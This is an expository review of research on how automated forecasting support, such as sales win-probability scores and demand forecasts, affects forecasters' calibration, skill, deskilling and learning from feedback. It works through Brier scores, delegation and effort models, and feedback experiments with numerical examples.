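# How automated decision support affects learning and skill in professional forecasting and judgement

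## Forecasting work, automated support and how skill is measured

In forecasting, automated decision support is software that computes a prediction from past data and shows it to a person who must make a forecast or is responsible for one. Sales teams, demand planners and weather services all use it. Forecasters who use such software for years may learn from it or may lose skills, and the accuracy of the final forecasts is not enough to tell which.

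### Two forecasting routines

In business-to-business (B2B) sales, where the customers are other companies, a seller records her open deals in a shared database and must state each month which of them will close. In Microsoft's sales software, she picks the category that best reflects her confidence in each deal, starting with "pipeline" for early or stalled deals. In other systems, she enters a percentage. Both are human-set scores based on a judgemental forecast, which she makes from her knowledge and experience without a formula determining the result.

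A deal's win probability now often appears next to an algorithmic score, a probability that a statistical or machine-learning model computes from past deals. Oracle's *What's the difference between win probability and predicted win probability?* describes software that keeps both numbers. When they differ by more than a set threshold, a warning icon appears beside the deal, and the seller can hover over it to compare them.

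If a forecaster sees the model's score before she has made up her mind, her own score is already partly a response to it. Some firms guard against this. At one, sellers recorded their forecasts before they saw the model's output and could then revise them. Bohanec, Robnik-Šikonja and Kljajić Borštnar (2017) designed and followed this routine in *Organizational Learning Supported by Machine Learning Models Coupled with General Explanation Methods*.

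Scores that people set can also reflect things other than their judgement. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *On Machine Learning towards Predictive Sales Pipeline Analytics*, built a scoring model for a large technology company and observed that many sellers there manipulated their ratings. Some underrated a deal so that colleagues with access to the same client would leave it alone, and others overrated deals under pressure from their managers. After the company released the model's weekly scores, the sellers' own ratings predicted wins better than before, but the research team also heard that some sellers looked at the model's report before entering a rating. Yan and colleagues took this to mean that the report helped sellers evaluate their deals. It may have, but a rating entered after seeing the model's report no longer measures what the seller can do alone.

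Demand planners estimate how much of each product customers will order. They usually start with an automated forecast and raise or lower it for exceptional circumstances. The planner's judgement enters the record through this change, called an adjustment or override. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied this routine in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, using more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies.

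### Scoring a stated probability

At the end of the month the seller finds out which deals she won. Learning what happened after making a forecast is called outcome feedback. It is rarely as clear in sales as in weather forecasting, where it either rained or did not, because a deal can slip into the next month without being won or lost.

To learn from outcomes, or to tell whether somebody else has, one needs a way of scoring a probability. The usual choice comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to "hedge", that is, to forecast something other than what they expected because it would score better. His remedy was the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

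Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability stated for each, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double today's figure for a yes-or-no event.)

Suppose the seller rates ten deals at 80% and wins five. Each win adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each loss adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the mean is 0.34. A model that assigns 50% to all ten is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25, which is better even though it does not distinguish between the deals.

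A little algebra shows why. If a forecaster states the same probability q for every deal and wins a fraction w of them, the score comes to

(q − w)² + w(1 − w)

The second term depends only on how many deals she won, and here it is 0.25. The first is the penalty for stating the wrong overall rate, which for the seller is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. This is why, as Brier observed, a forecaster who cannot distinguish one occasion from another does best by stating the base rate, the share of occasions on which the event occurs. The same algebra removes the temptation to hedge. If w is instead the probability she privately believes, her expected score is lowest when q equals w. This protects against distortion only if she cares about her Brier score, and the sellers who underrated deals to keep colleagues away plainly cared about something else.

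Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A seller who says 80% and wins half the time is badly calibrated, and some of Brier's colleagues were too. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that he tabulated, it rained on about half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when forecasters gave higher probabilities (it rained only 7% of the time when they said under 20%), but the probabilities needed adjusting.

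The model that gives every deal a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated on these ten deals, but it doesn't help a seller decide which client to visit. If she had instead put 80% on the five deals she went on to win and 20% on the five she lost, she would have scored 0.04. A tool could plausibly improve a forecaster's calibration without improving her ability to tell likely wins from likely losses, or the reverse, and a single average score will not show which has happened.

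Now suppose she copies the model and enters 50% for every deal. Her recorded score improves from 0.34 to 0.25, even if her own judgement hasn't changed. To test her judgement, we can have her rate ten new deals without the model. Suppose she again wins five. If she rates them all at 80%, as before, she scores 0.34 again. If she rates them all at 60%, she scores 0.26. That is slightly worse than her score from copying, but it shows that she has learned, because her own estimates are now much closer to the 50% she wins.

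The example keeps the number of wins at five so that the scores are comparable, but in real months the number varies. A seller who rates ten deals at 80% and happens to win seven scores 0.22 without any change in her judgement, so ten deals are far too few to judge anyone by.

### Performance with the tool and skill without it

The two quantities in the example are assisted performance, which is accuracy while the automated output is available, and unaided skill, which is accuracy on the same kind of task without it.

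Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between learning and performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer, and performance as the temporary fluctuations measurable during practice or straight after it. Either can change without the other. The paper describes a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Honzik put rats through a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that never found food at the end kept making many errors, while rats that always found food made few. A third group got food only from day 11. Its error rate matched that of the unfed rats until then, and then dropped at once to about the level of the rats that had always been fed. The third group had been learning the maze before day 11, although its error rate had not shown it.

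The opposite case is more relevant to automated support. Practice that brings quick gains, such as repeating the same thing, often leads to less lasting learning than practice that produces more errors. Soderstrom and Bjork add that learners tend to judge how much they have learned by their current performance. A seller watching her copied scores improve could easily make the same mistake.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) illustrates how much performance with help can differ from performance without it. In its experiment, 111 people played a board game with an AI assistant and finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, against 21.5 for 100 people who played without it. In later rounds without help, the first group's advantage was a quarter of a disc, with a confidence interval from −0.58 to 1.09, so there may have been no advantage. Players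 who did better with the assistant also tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). This correlation doesn't show that the help did damage, because weaker players may have relied on it more. The game also differs from forecasting, and the result doesn't show what months of use would do.

Even a later unaided round is not sufficient by itself, because the seller who moved from 80% to 60% might have done so without any model, just by noticing that she wins half her deals. Her change needs to be compared with that of sellers who never had the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) formalize this in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, mainly with medical decisions in mind. They define four effects at a given decision, each a difference in average outcomes between two histories of exposure to the algorithm.

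| Effect | History of exposure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Help on every decision, including this one | No help at any point |
| Immediate | Help for the first time on this decision | No help at any point |
| Habituation | Help on every decision, including this one | Help for the first time on this decision |
| Skilling | Help on every earlier decision, none on this one | No help at any point |

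The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, and it describes assisted performance. A tool can help less on the hundredth day than on the first, for instance because users have begun to agree with it indiscriminately or ignore it. The skilling effect concerns unaided skill, and the other three effects do not determine it. Researchers have mostly not studied these changes over time. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 examined how people's behaviour shifts with repeated use.

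### Losing a skill, never acquiring one, and accepting without checking

A negative skilling effect means that people who had the tool now do worse without it than people who never had it. Their skill may have declined, or it may have stayed the same while colleagues working unaided improved. Wang and Baiocchi read a negative effect as a sign of deskilling, but that word is better kept for the first case.

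Deskilling, strictly, is the loss of an unaided skill that a person once had. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish it from upskilling inhibition, where trainees do not meet enough hard cases to develop the skill in the first place. Others call this never-skilling. On a sales team, a veteran who has stopped thinking about her deals may recover with practice, but a recruit who has only ever confirmed the model's scores has no earlier skill to recover. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* (2025) lists a further possibility, mis-skilling, in which a tool's errors or bias reinforce the wrong behaviour. A seller who learns to judge deals the way a badly calibrated model scores them would be an example.

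Sources disagree somewhat over how easy deskilling is to detect. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which covers medical training, treats it as the most visible kind of failure, since a person who used to pass an assessment starts to do worse on it. Natali and colleagues regard it as gradual, often imperceptible and hard to measure, particularly where the skill is tacit. Both can be right. A decline is easy to see when people are assessed before the tool arrives and again after they have used it for a while. But many forecasting offices keep only the final forecast, so an improving tool could hide a decline in a forecaster's own skill for years.

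How people use a tool may matter as much as whether they have it. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the result of many acts of passive acceptance, in which a person adopts an automated output without forming or checking their own judgement. Each act may be reasonable and efficient on its own. Two recent experiments also link the risk to how people use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, concludes that the central issue is how much independent thinking people keep up while help is available. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) distinguishes uses of AI that replace a learner's thinking from uses that sustain it. It claims that giving people fewer ready-made answers may preserve what they can later do alone, but that raising their performance above that of people who never had AI is a further challenge.

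Passive acceptance is also hard to observe. A seller who thinks carefully about a deal and agrees with the model's 50% forecast leaves the same record as one who copies it. To tell them apart, a researcher needs more data, such as a forecast the seller made before seeing the model's score or a set of cases in which the model is wrong.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models of learning show what follows from assumptions about how a forecaster behaves. For example, if she studies her errors only because they have bad consequences for her, a tool that removes those consequences will also stop her from studying them. A model can make this reasoning exact and identify the conditions under which it fails, but it cannot show how many forecasters behave this way.

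Laboratory experiments can assign a tool at random and then take it away, so they can measure unaided skill directly through a withdrawal test, which compares people who had the tool with people who never did. Their weakness is that they are short. The logic-puzzle experiment, which used a simulated assistant, measured short-term skill in a controlled task. An experiment like this can show whether people learned a new skill more slowly, but it can't show much about the erosion of a skill that took ten years to build. Randomising help separately for each decision also causes a problem, because the help a person gets on some cases affects how she handles the others. Wang and Baiocchi show that the estimate of the tool's overall effect is then generally biased.

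Studies inside companies involve real forecasters working with real money. They are good evidence on assisted performance but much weaker evidence on unaided skill, since a company that has paid for a tool has little reason to switch it off to see how its staff manage without it. Sales forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can also affect the outcomes they predict. Yan and colleagues point out that sellers may put more effort into the deals that the model rates highly, and so help to make its predictions come true.

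Long records from professions that have used automated guidance for years cover whole careers, which no experiment does. They can show whether people still improve on the guidance, and whether that margin is growing or shrinking. But a shrinking margin does not necessarily mean that forecasters have got worse, because the guidance may have improved. Once everyone in a profession sees the guidance before forecasting, the record no longer includes unaided forecasts that could show whether forecasters' own skill has declined.

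## Models of how automated support changes learning

An automated score can help a forecaster learn by giving her something to compare with her own estimate, or it can hinder learning by removing her reason to make one. The models below describe these effects over many decisions. Most of their assumptions come from general findings about learning and forgetting, and few come from measurements of forecasters.

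### How support can teach and how it can prevent learning

Forecasters can learn from a model's score by treating it as a second opinion. A seller who gives a deal a 70% chance of closing and then sees that the model gives it 35% has a reason to review the deal. She may find that the customer has no budget, and if this happens with several more deals, she may start asking about budgets earlier. This works only if she has her own estimate to compare with the model's.

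A score can also give a seller feedback sooner than the outcome would. A large deal may take nine months to close, and by then she may have forgotten why she was confident, whereas the score may fall the week after the customer cancels a meeting. But the score is only a forecast, so a seller who treats it as the right answer learns to agree with the model, which helps her only where the model forecasts better than she does.

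*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) offers some experimental support for this kind of learning. Participants predicted risk themselves before seeing any algorithmic input. The algorithm beat these first predictions significantly less often under two policies that gave advice selectively than under the other arrangements. The researchers took this as a sign of learning. But they measured the effect while participants were still receiving advice, so it is weaker evidence of lasting skill than a test after the advice was withdrawn would be.

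Support can also reduce a forecaster's practice. If she copies the score, she doesn't weigh the evidence herself, and a skill she rarely uses is likely to weaken. Even if she still reads the notes on each deal, she may read them less carefully when an answer is already on the screen. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) bases its account of learning on this loss of attention. Its central assumption is that, when people receive the same correct feedback, the task and the assistant's apparent reliability affect what they retain only by changing how they check the answers. People may then learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know makes mistakes, because they can sensibly stop checking the reliable one. This claim is theoretical, and the paper develops it through a simulation.

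### Missing feedback

People need an outcome to check a forecast against, and a model's score can also prevent them from getting a useful one. Suppose a model gives a deal a 10% chance, so the seller drops it to work on others. The customer hears nothing more and buys elsewhere. At the end of the quarter the database shows a loss, but nobody has found out whether a normal effort would have won the deal.

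The record of a neglected deal is worse than no record, because it seems to confirm the model. If the model gives a deal a 10% chance and the deal is lost, the forecast earns an excellent Brier score of 0.01. A seller who privately thought the chance was 50% gets no sign that she may have been right. She has a little more reason to trust low forecasts, and when the firm retrains the model, neglected deals will look like hopeless ones in the data. Weather forecasters do not face this problem, because their predictions do not affect the weather.

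In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) modelled a decision maker who supervises a machine and learns about its accuracy over time. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. In each case, she and the machine both judge yes or no. She doesn't know which of them is the better judge, but if she did, she would follow that one whenever they disagreed. She starts with a probability b that the machine is better and uses Bayes' rule to update it on new evidence. The crucial assumption is that she sees whether the machine was right only if she acts. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

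Once she trusts the machine enough to follow it, she acts on the cases it flags and on no others, so she tests only its "yes" answers. The mathematics is easiest in terms of the log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)), which rise when she becomes more confident in the machine. Let α be the share of cases needing action that a machine flags, and f the share of other cases that it flags by mistake, with subscripts B and W for the better and the worse type of machine. A correct flag raises the log-odds by log(α_B/α_W), and a false alarm lowers them by log(f_W/f_B). If the machine is in fact the better type, the average change per case is

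w × α_B × log(α_B/α_W) − (1 − w) × f_B × log(f_W/f_B)

where w is the share of all cases that need action. When w is small, the second term dominates, and the decision maker loses confidence in a machine that deserves it.

Suppose a better sales model flags 90% of winnable deals and 20% of hopeless ones, and a worse model flags 60% and 40%. A seller using the better model then tends to gain confidence in it only if more than about 28% of deals are winnable. Below that, her confidence falls. She drops the hopeless deals the model doesn't flag, so she never sees that it was right about them, but she wastes time on the hopeless deals it does flag and trusts it less after each one. Eventually she starts to overrule it. She then pursues deals that she likes but the model doesn't flag, finds that it was often right about them, and begins to trust it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this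 cycle never ends.

When most deals are winnable, the seller can make the opposite mistake and become permanently convinced that a worse model is better than she is. With these rates, this can happen once more than about 53% of deals can be won. Most of what the worse model flags then turns out well anyway, so the average change is positive even for that model. When between 28% and 53% of deals can be won, she eventually learns whether the model is better or worse than she is.

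These results concern what people learn about the machine. The model holds the decision maker's own accuracy fixed, so it cannot show her skill rising or falling. It does show that a forecaster may keep overruling a good tool because she has seen an unrepresentative sample of its work, even if she has no particular dislike of algorithms. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively". In sales, that could mean working a few low-scored deals chosen at random and accepting some lost time.

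### Skill and reliance that change together

The seller's own skill does change in a model by Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. A person faces many similar tasks in each period. She does some of them herself and delegates the rest to an AI system, which in forecasting corresponds to passive acceptance of its output. Her unaided skill θ runs from 0, the level to which an unpractised person drifts, to 1, the best possible performance. The share of tasks that she delegates is d, and the system's skill is θₐ. Two equations describe how skill and delegation change:

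change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − d)(1 − θ) − Δdθ]

change in d = κd(1 − d) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − d)(1 − θ) is learning from practice, which is larger when she does more tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. Δdθ is forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates, and Δ sets its strength. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is her average loss when she works alone and (1 − θₐ)² is the system's. If her loss is larger, she delegates more, and κ sets how fast she adjusts. The factors θ(1 − θ) and d(1 − d) keep θ and d between 0 and 1.

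If a person always delegates the same share d, her skill settles at (1 − d)/(1 − d + Δd), wherever she started. If the share responds to results, she ends up either with full skill and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything. Which outcome she reaches depends on where she starts, so two people who start close together but on opposite sides of the dividing line end up far apart. Huang and Vishnoi call this path dependence.

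The following example is illustrative and does not estimate the skill of real sellers. It uses the paper's default settings (θₐ = 0.5, κ = 3, Δ = 2) and treats one unit of the model's time as one period. Three sellers start with a skill of 0.4. One never uses the tool, another begins by copying its score on 20% of her deals, and the third begins by copying it on 30%.

For the last of these, the first period works out as follows. Her skill changes by 0.4 × 0.6 × [0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4] = 0.043, which takes it to about 0.44. Her delegated share changes by 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × [0.36 − 0.25] = 0.069, which takes it to about 37%. The seller without the tool gains 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and reaches 0.54. Repeating the calculation gives these paths:

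| Period | No tool: skill | Starts at 20%: skill | Starts at 20%: share delegated | Starts at 30%: skill | Starts at 30%: share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 27% | 0.45 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 24% | 0.42 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 18% | 0.35 | 66% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 10% | 0.23 | 91% |

The seller who starts by delegating 20% learns slowly, but by period 2 she is slightly better than the tool. Her work then compares well with the tool's scores, so she copies them less and practises more. The seller who starts at 30% improves at first but never catches up with the tool. She keeps delegating more, and from period 3 she forgets faster than she learns. If she had kept delegating 30%, her skill would have settled at 0.54, above the tool's. In this model she loses skill because she relies on the tool more each time it outperforms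 her.

Her manager might not notice that her unaided skill is declining, because her average loss over all her deals, including those she delegates, stays between 0.28 and 0.33 for all eight periods. Her loss on the deals she judges alone rises from 0.36 to 0.59.

The seller who delegates 30% starts with a lower average loss than the seller without the tool (0.33 against 0.36), but falls behind after one period. Huang and Vishnoi prove that any such advantage ends by the time the person working alone would have matched the system. With a system of skill 0.8, the advantage could last until the fifth period in this example. A more capable system therefore looks beneficial for longer, and also shifts the dividing line so that more starting points lead to loss of skill.

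One assumption behind the long-run loss is that a person who works alone always reaches full skill in the end, so any imperfect system must eventually fall behind her. This may not hold in sales forecasting. A seller who gets a few dozen noisy outcomes a year could stop improving well below the tool's level. Delegating would then still produce better forecasts after many years, even though it would leave her less skilled than she might have been.

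Long-run skill also depends on whether people learn from work they have delegated. In one variant, the person studies the system's output, and β measures how much she learns from it. The low-skill destination then rises from zero to βθₐ/(β + Δ). If she learns from the tool's scores as fast as she forgets through lack of practice (β = Δ), she ends with half the tool's skill. The model still has a destination with low skill and heavy delegation.

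Huang and Vishnoi do not claim to have calibrated the model to human behaviour, but they explain how a firm could. It would record which tasks people delegate, occasionally test those people without help, and estimate Δ and κ from the changes. Experiments that remove AI help have found that people learned less in some tasks, which is consistent with the direction of the model, but they do not establish that a dividing line exists or show where it would lie for forecasters.

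### When more assistance lowers output

In the delegation model, people react to past results. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, instead assume that a person chooses how hard to work. Her input to a task is

x = e + h(s, a)

Here e is her effort, s is her skill, a is the level of AI assistance, and h rises with both skill and assistance. Output increases with her total input, x = e + h(s, a), though by less and less, and effort has a constant cost per unit. She therefore works until x reaches x*, the level beyond which more effort is not worth it. Her effort is x* − h(s, a), or zero if skill and assistance already reach x*, so more assistance reduces her effort until it reaches zero.

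Putting in less effort when assisted does no harm if a worker's skill is fixed, because the tool supplies whatever she no longer does. But in the full model, people move between skill levels. They rise a level at a rate that depends on their effort and fall a level at a constant rate μ. Because assistance reduces effort, more of it leaves a larger share of people at the lower levels. Aouad and colleagues prove that average long-run output can first rise and then fall as assistance increases.

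A hypothetical sales team with two levels of skill shows how this can happen. Beginners produce 2 units each with or without assistance, because they use it to save effort. Experienced sellers produce 2.8 units unaided, 3.2 with moderate assistance and 3.6 with strong assistance. But because assisted beginners put in less effort, fewer of them progress, and the share of experienced sellers falls from 52% unaided to 38% with moderate assistance and 9% with strong assistance. Average output therefore rises from 2.42 to 2.46 units and then falls to 2.14. Strong assistance makes no one at a given skill level less productive, but it lowers the average because fewer people reach the higher level. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

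The theorem holds only if skill decays fast enough. Aouad and colleagues say the effect is unlikely for foundational skills, which people barely forget, but expect it for advanced and newly acquired ones. Judging a negotiation may be closer to either kind, and without a measured rate of decay for forecasters, it's hard to say whether the falling part of the curve applies to them. The result also depends on treating help and effort as substitutes. A tool that pointed a seller to the three clients most worth studying could make her effort more productive, and she might then put in more.

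The main analysis assumes that people do not consider how taking a shortcut today will affect their skill. Some evidence supports this. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) cite an experiment by Poulidis and colleagues in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term harm. But foresight may not prevent the problem. Aouad and colleagues find that the paradox persists when people look ahead, and Singh and colleagues describe a separate model by Caosun and Aral in which a far-sighted decision maker rationally accepts a long-run loss of skill.

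An unreliable tool can reduce output even if skill never changes. Suppose the tool either works or fails completely, and a person has to choose her level of effort before she knows which it will do. If the tool performs better when it works but fails just as often, she will put in less effort and lose more when it fails. Aouad and colleagues show that under some conditions the extra losses outweigh the gains. Singh and colleagues summarise a model by Lu and Tomlin in which showing managers a full AI demand forecast can also reduce their effort, so much that the company does better to disclose only part of it.

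### Paying to keep people able to take over

An employer might protect workers' skills even if the workers themselves won't. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm decides how much of the work to route through a worker whose output is below the AI system's. The system's capability, α, is its output when it works. It fails with probability π, in which case the worker does the task alone. Involving her lowers current output, so the firm does it only to build her skill for later.

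Her skill next period is

s + (1 − π)[h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where h is how involved she is, from 0 to 1, φ is how fast she learns and γ is how fast she loses skill when the system does the work. The loss is proportional to (1 − π), since she loses practice only when the system works. The learning is proportional to π(1 − π), so she learns most from a system that usually works and sometimes fails. Her skill stays constant at an involvement of γ/(φπ + γ).

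Singh and colleagues use a learning rate of φ = 0.5 and an erosion rate of γ = 0.3 for an illustrative plot. At these rates, a worker needs an involvement of about 0.57 to keep her skill if the system fails 45% of the time, and about 0.92 if it fails 5% of the time. As the system improves, she needs to do more of the work to remain able to replace it, but the firm has less reason to involve her because it will seldom need her. Singh and colleagues show that a firm whose workers cannot leave reduces their involvement as it expects fewer failures. The firm also gives the most involvement to the least skilled workers, who learn the most from it and whose wages rise the least.

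When workers can change employers, they take their skills with them, so the firm loses some of the return on its investment in those skills. If workers care little about what a job teaches, the firm invests less than it would if they could not leave. If they care a lot, firms that all pay the same wages may compete by offering jobs that build skill. This favours more skilled workers, for whom extra skill is worth the most in the labour market. A sales team with high turnover could therefore protect its best forecasters' skills while its recruits confirm automated scores.

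Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to forecasting. The first is that workers who are already as good as the system keep their skill however little work they do, so the model excludes the case of a veteran who outperforms the tool and then loses skill. The second is that failures are obvious because the system is either on or off. A forecasting model trained before a recession will keep producing plausible percentages during one, and somebody has to notice that they are wrong before anyone can take over. A firm would probably need more skill in reserve for this kind of failure than for a system that simply stops. Singh and colleagues explain how firms could measure the model's quantities from workflow data, but the values they use for their plots are illustrative.

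### Learning the wrong lesson from a prediction

In the last three models, the danger comes from too little practice or effort. A person can also pay full attention to a prediction, reason correctly about it and still end up with a worse understanding than before. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) study this in *2-Step Agent* with a perfectly rational Bayesian decision maker, who sees a prediction for a new case but not the data behind it. She first uses the prediction to update her beliefs about the world, including how well her possible actions work, and then chooses an action.

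Their example is a doctor who sees a prediction that a cancer patient will live for two months. If she believes the earlier patients in the data had minimal treatment, a stronger treatment may help. If she believes they had the strongest treatment available, the same prediction suggests that treatment does little and that palliative care would be kinder. Similarly, a 20% win probability for a sale could mean that the deal is hopeless, or that sellers have usually neglected deals like it.

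In the simulation, the model estimates survival from one patient characteristic and doesn't take the treatment into account. For an average patient, the equations reduce to

predicted survival in months = 4 + (effect per unit of dose) × (average past dose)

The true effect is 1 month per unit and the average past dose for such a patient was 12 units, so the prediction is 16 months, 12 of them from treatment. The doctor must choose between 10 and 20 units and gives the larger dose if she expects it to add more than 5 months. A doctor with correct beliefs expects it to add 10 months and gives it. A doctor who starts with the correct effect but firmly believes that past patients received 30 units can explain the prediction only by concluding that each unit adds 12/30 = 0.4 months. She then expects the larger dose to add 4 months and gives the smaller one, so her patient loses 10 months. Without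 the prediction, she would have given the larger dose.

This hand calculation simplifies the simulation, in which the doctor is uncertain about several quantities at once, but the mechanism is the same. Nyberg and colleagues varied one belief at a time and compared outcomes with and without the prediction. When the doctor was wrong only about the effect of treatment, the prediction corrected her belief and outcomes improved. When she was wrong about past treatment, it could mislead her and make outcomes worse than with no support. The prediction model was well specified, so improving its accuracy would not have solved the problem.

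The result depends on people drawing inferences about causes from a prediction. A seller who glances at a score and moves on will not be misled in this way, but she will not learn anything from it either. Nyberg and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian reasoning is unrealistic for humans. They simulated a single update on synthetic data, so they do not show whether a mistaken lesson would persist after further outcomes. A seller who drops the deals she now thinks hopeless may never see those outcomes. Users' beliefs about what happened to the cases in the training data would be fairly easy to measure. Nyberg and colleagues suggest asking prospective users about these beliefs before giving them the tool, and then training those whose beliefs would mislead them.

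## Experiments on learning from one's own forecasts

An automated score can hold back a forecaster's learning only if she would have learned something without it. In Huang and Vishnoi's delegation model, a person who works alone always reaches full skill eventually. Psychologists have tested how much people actually learn by having them forecast repeatedly without an algorithm. People who saw only the outcomes often learned little. Those who also received a summary of their errors usually did better, mostly by becoming less biased or less overconfident.

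### Learning from several imperfect signals

In a cue-learning experiment, a person predicts an outcome from several signals, or cues, each informative but unreliable. She might predict students' exam results from their past grades, coursework marks and absences, learning the actual result after each prediction. The experimenter decides how much each cue counts and adds random error, so even someone who weighs the cues perfectly will make mistakes. A seller similarly judges a deal by the customer's budget, the size of the order and how quickly the customer returns her calls.

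In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) review earlier work on outcome feedback, which means telling people the actual result after they make a prediction. They report that people learned nothing from it in many experiments with more than two or three cues, or where a cue was not linearly related to the outcome. In some complex tasks it made predictions worse. Hoffman and colleagues gave people 200 rounds of practice with three cues, in a task where random error made up 12% of the variation. Perfect use of the cues would have produced a correlation of 0.94 between predictions and outcomes, but the average participant reached 0.21.

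Psychologists disagree about why people learn poorly from outcomes. Brehmer argued in a 1980 review that people lack the mental equipment for tasks that depend partly on chance, so they drop a correct rule when it fails and go back to rules they had already rejected. Todd and Hammond had suggested in 1965 that the problem is the feedback, because an outcome does not show people what to change. If a seller loses a deal she rated as 70% likely to close, she may have given too much weight to the customer's budget or to friendly phone calls, or she may have been unlucky.

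Niu and Harvey favour the second explanation. People learn faster in experiments where each cue is an adviser's estimate of the answer, and the outcome shows directly which adviser was closer. This suggests that a seller could learn how far to trust a model's score well before she learns to weigh the evidence herself.

Chance would slow learning even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose that deals with an approved budget close 60% of the time and deals without one close 40% of the time. If a seller sees n deals of each kind, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is about √(0.48/n). She needs 48 of each kind before the true gap of 20 percentage points is twice its standard error. At 30 deals a year, it would take her more than three years to see those 96 deals and learn about this one cue, even if she kept count.

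### What people learn from outcomes alone

Niu and Harvey tested how outcome feedback affects forecasts of inflation. They analysed the answers of 87 people recruited online. For each unnamed country, participants saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's figure and stated the chance that their forecast was within 20% of the truth. One group learned the true figure after each of the first ten countries, then forecast ten more without feedback. The other group received no feedback. If feedback had only made people try harder, its effect should have disappeared when the feedback stopped.

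The effect lasted into the second session, when the people who had earlier received feedback overestimated inflation by 0.24 percentage points on average, against 0.37 for the others. But their average absolute error was almost the same (0.87 points against 0.88), because their forecasts had become more scattered. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the outcomes made inflation look more volatile than people had assumed, and that people then imitated this volatility in their forecasts.

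Feedback also made people less overconfident. In the second session, the group that had received feedback put the chance that a forecast was within 20% of the truth at 47% on average, and the other group put it at 60%. Both figures were far too high, since the reported averages imply that only about 23% of forecasts came that close. The Brier scores of these confidence judgements, where lower is better, were 0.28 with earlier feedback and 0.36 without. Both groups would have done much better by stating 23% every time, which would have scored about 0.18.

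In a second experiment, Niu and Harvey varied how often people saw the outcome and found that seeing it more often did not help more. They think that people learn the direction of their bias and then gain nothing from further feedback. Their review of older experiments also found that, with the exception of one small experiment, outcome feedback improved people's confidence judgements only when the questions were closely related. When Subbotin asked people which of two European capitals was larger, feedback reduced their underconfidence on easy questions, but it had no effect when he mixed unrelated questions.

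### Calibration reports and information about the task

In *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, a study of working sales forecasters, Legerstee and Franses (2011) sort earlier laboratory research by what information the forecaster receives. The examples below apply these categories to a seller.

| Kind of feedback | What a seller might find out |
|---|---|
| Outcome | She lost the deal that she rated at 80% |
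| Performance | She has won half of the deals that she rated at 80% |
| Cognitive process | Her ratings depend heavily on how friendly the customer is |
| Task properties | Deals with an approved budget close 60% of the time, and others 40% |

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), Benson and Önkal compared calibration reports, a form of performance feedback, with outcome feedback and two other statistical reports. Participants forecast 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions, naming the winner of each game and giving a probability between 0.5 and 1 that they were right. They received feedback before each of the last three sessions. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to state probabilities that were too high. The improvement came in one step rather than gradually, which fits the idea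 that people learn the direction of their bias once.

In Benson and Önkal's study, participants who saw only their predictions and the scores of the games became less biased on average, but their calibration and overall probability score got worse over the four weeks. Niu and Harvey point out that the study had no group without feedback, so the change in bias may have come from practice.

Experiments with share prices and other time series also tend to favour performance feedback, though not for every kind of forecast. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that calibration improved even with simple outcome feedback, but a separate measure of skill improved only when people received performance feedback or saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence. In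 *Feedback-labelling synergies in judgmental stock price forecasting* (Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues, 2003), 59 business students forecast 30 Istanbul shares a week ahead in three sessions. Outcome feedback worked almost as well as a calibration report when the students gave a price range and knew the company's name, but it did not help when they gave the probability of a rise or fall.

Forecasters who give a range have to say how uncertain they are, and how uncertain to be may be the easiest thing to learn from outcomes. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay found that people's ranges were too narrow at first and improved after feedback, mainly because people learned how noisy the series they were forecasting were.

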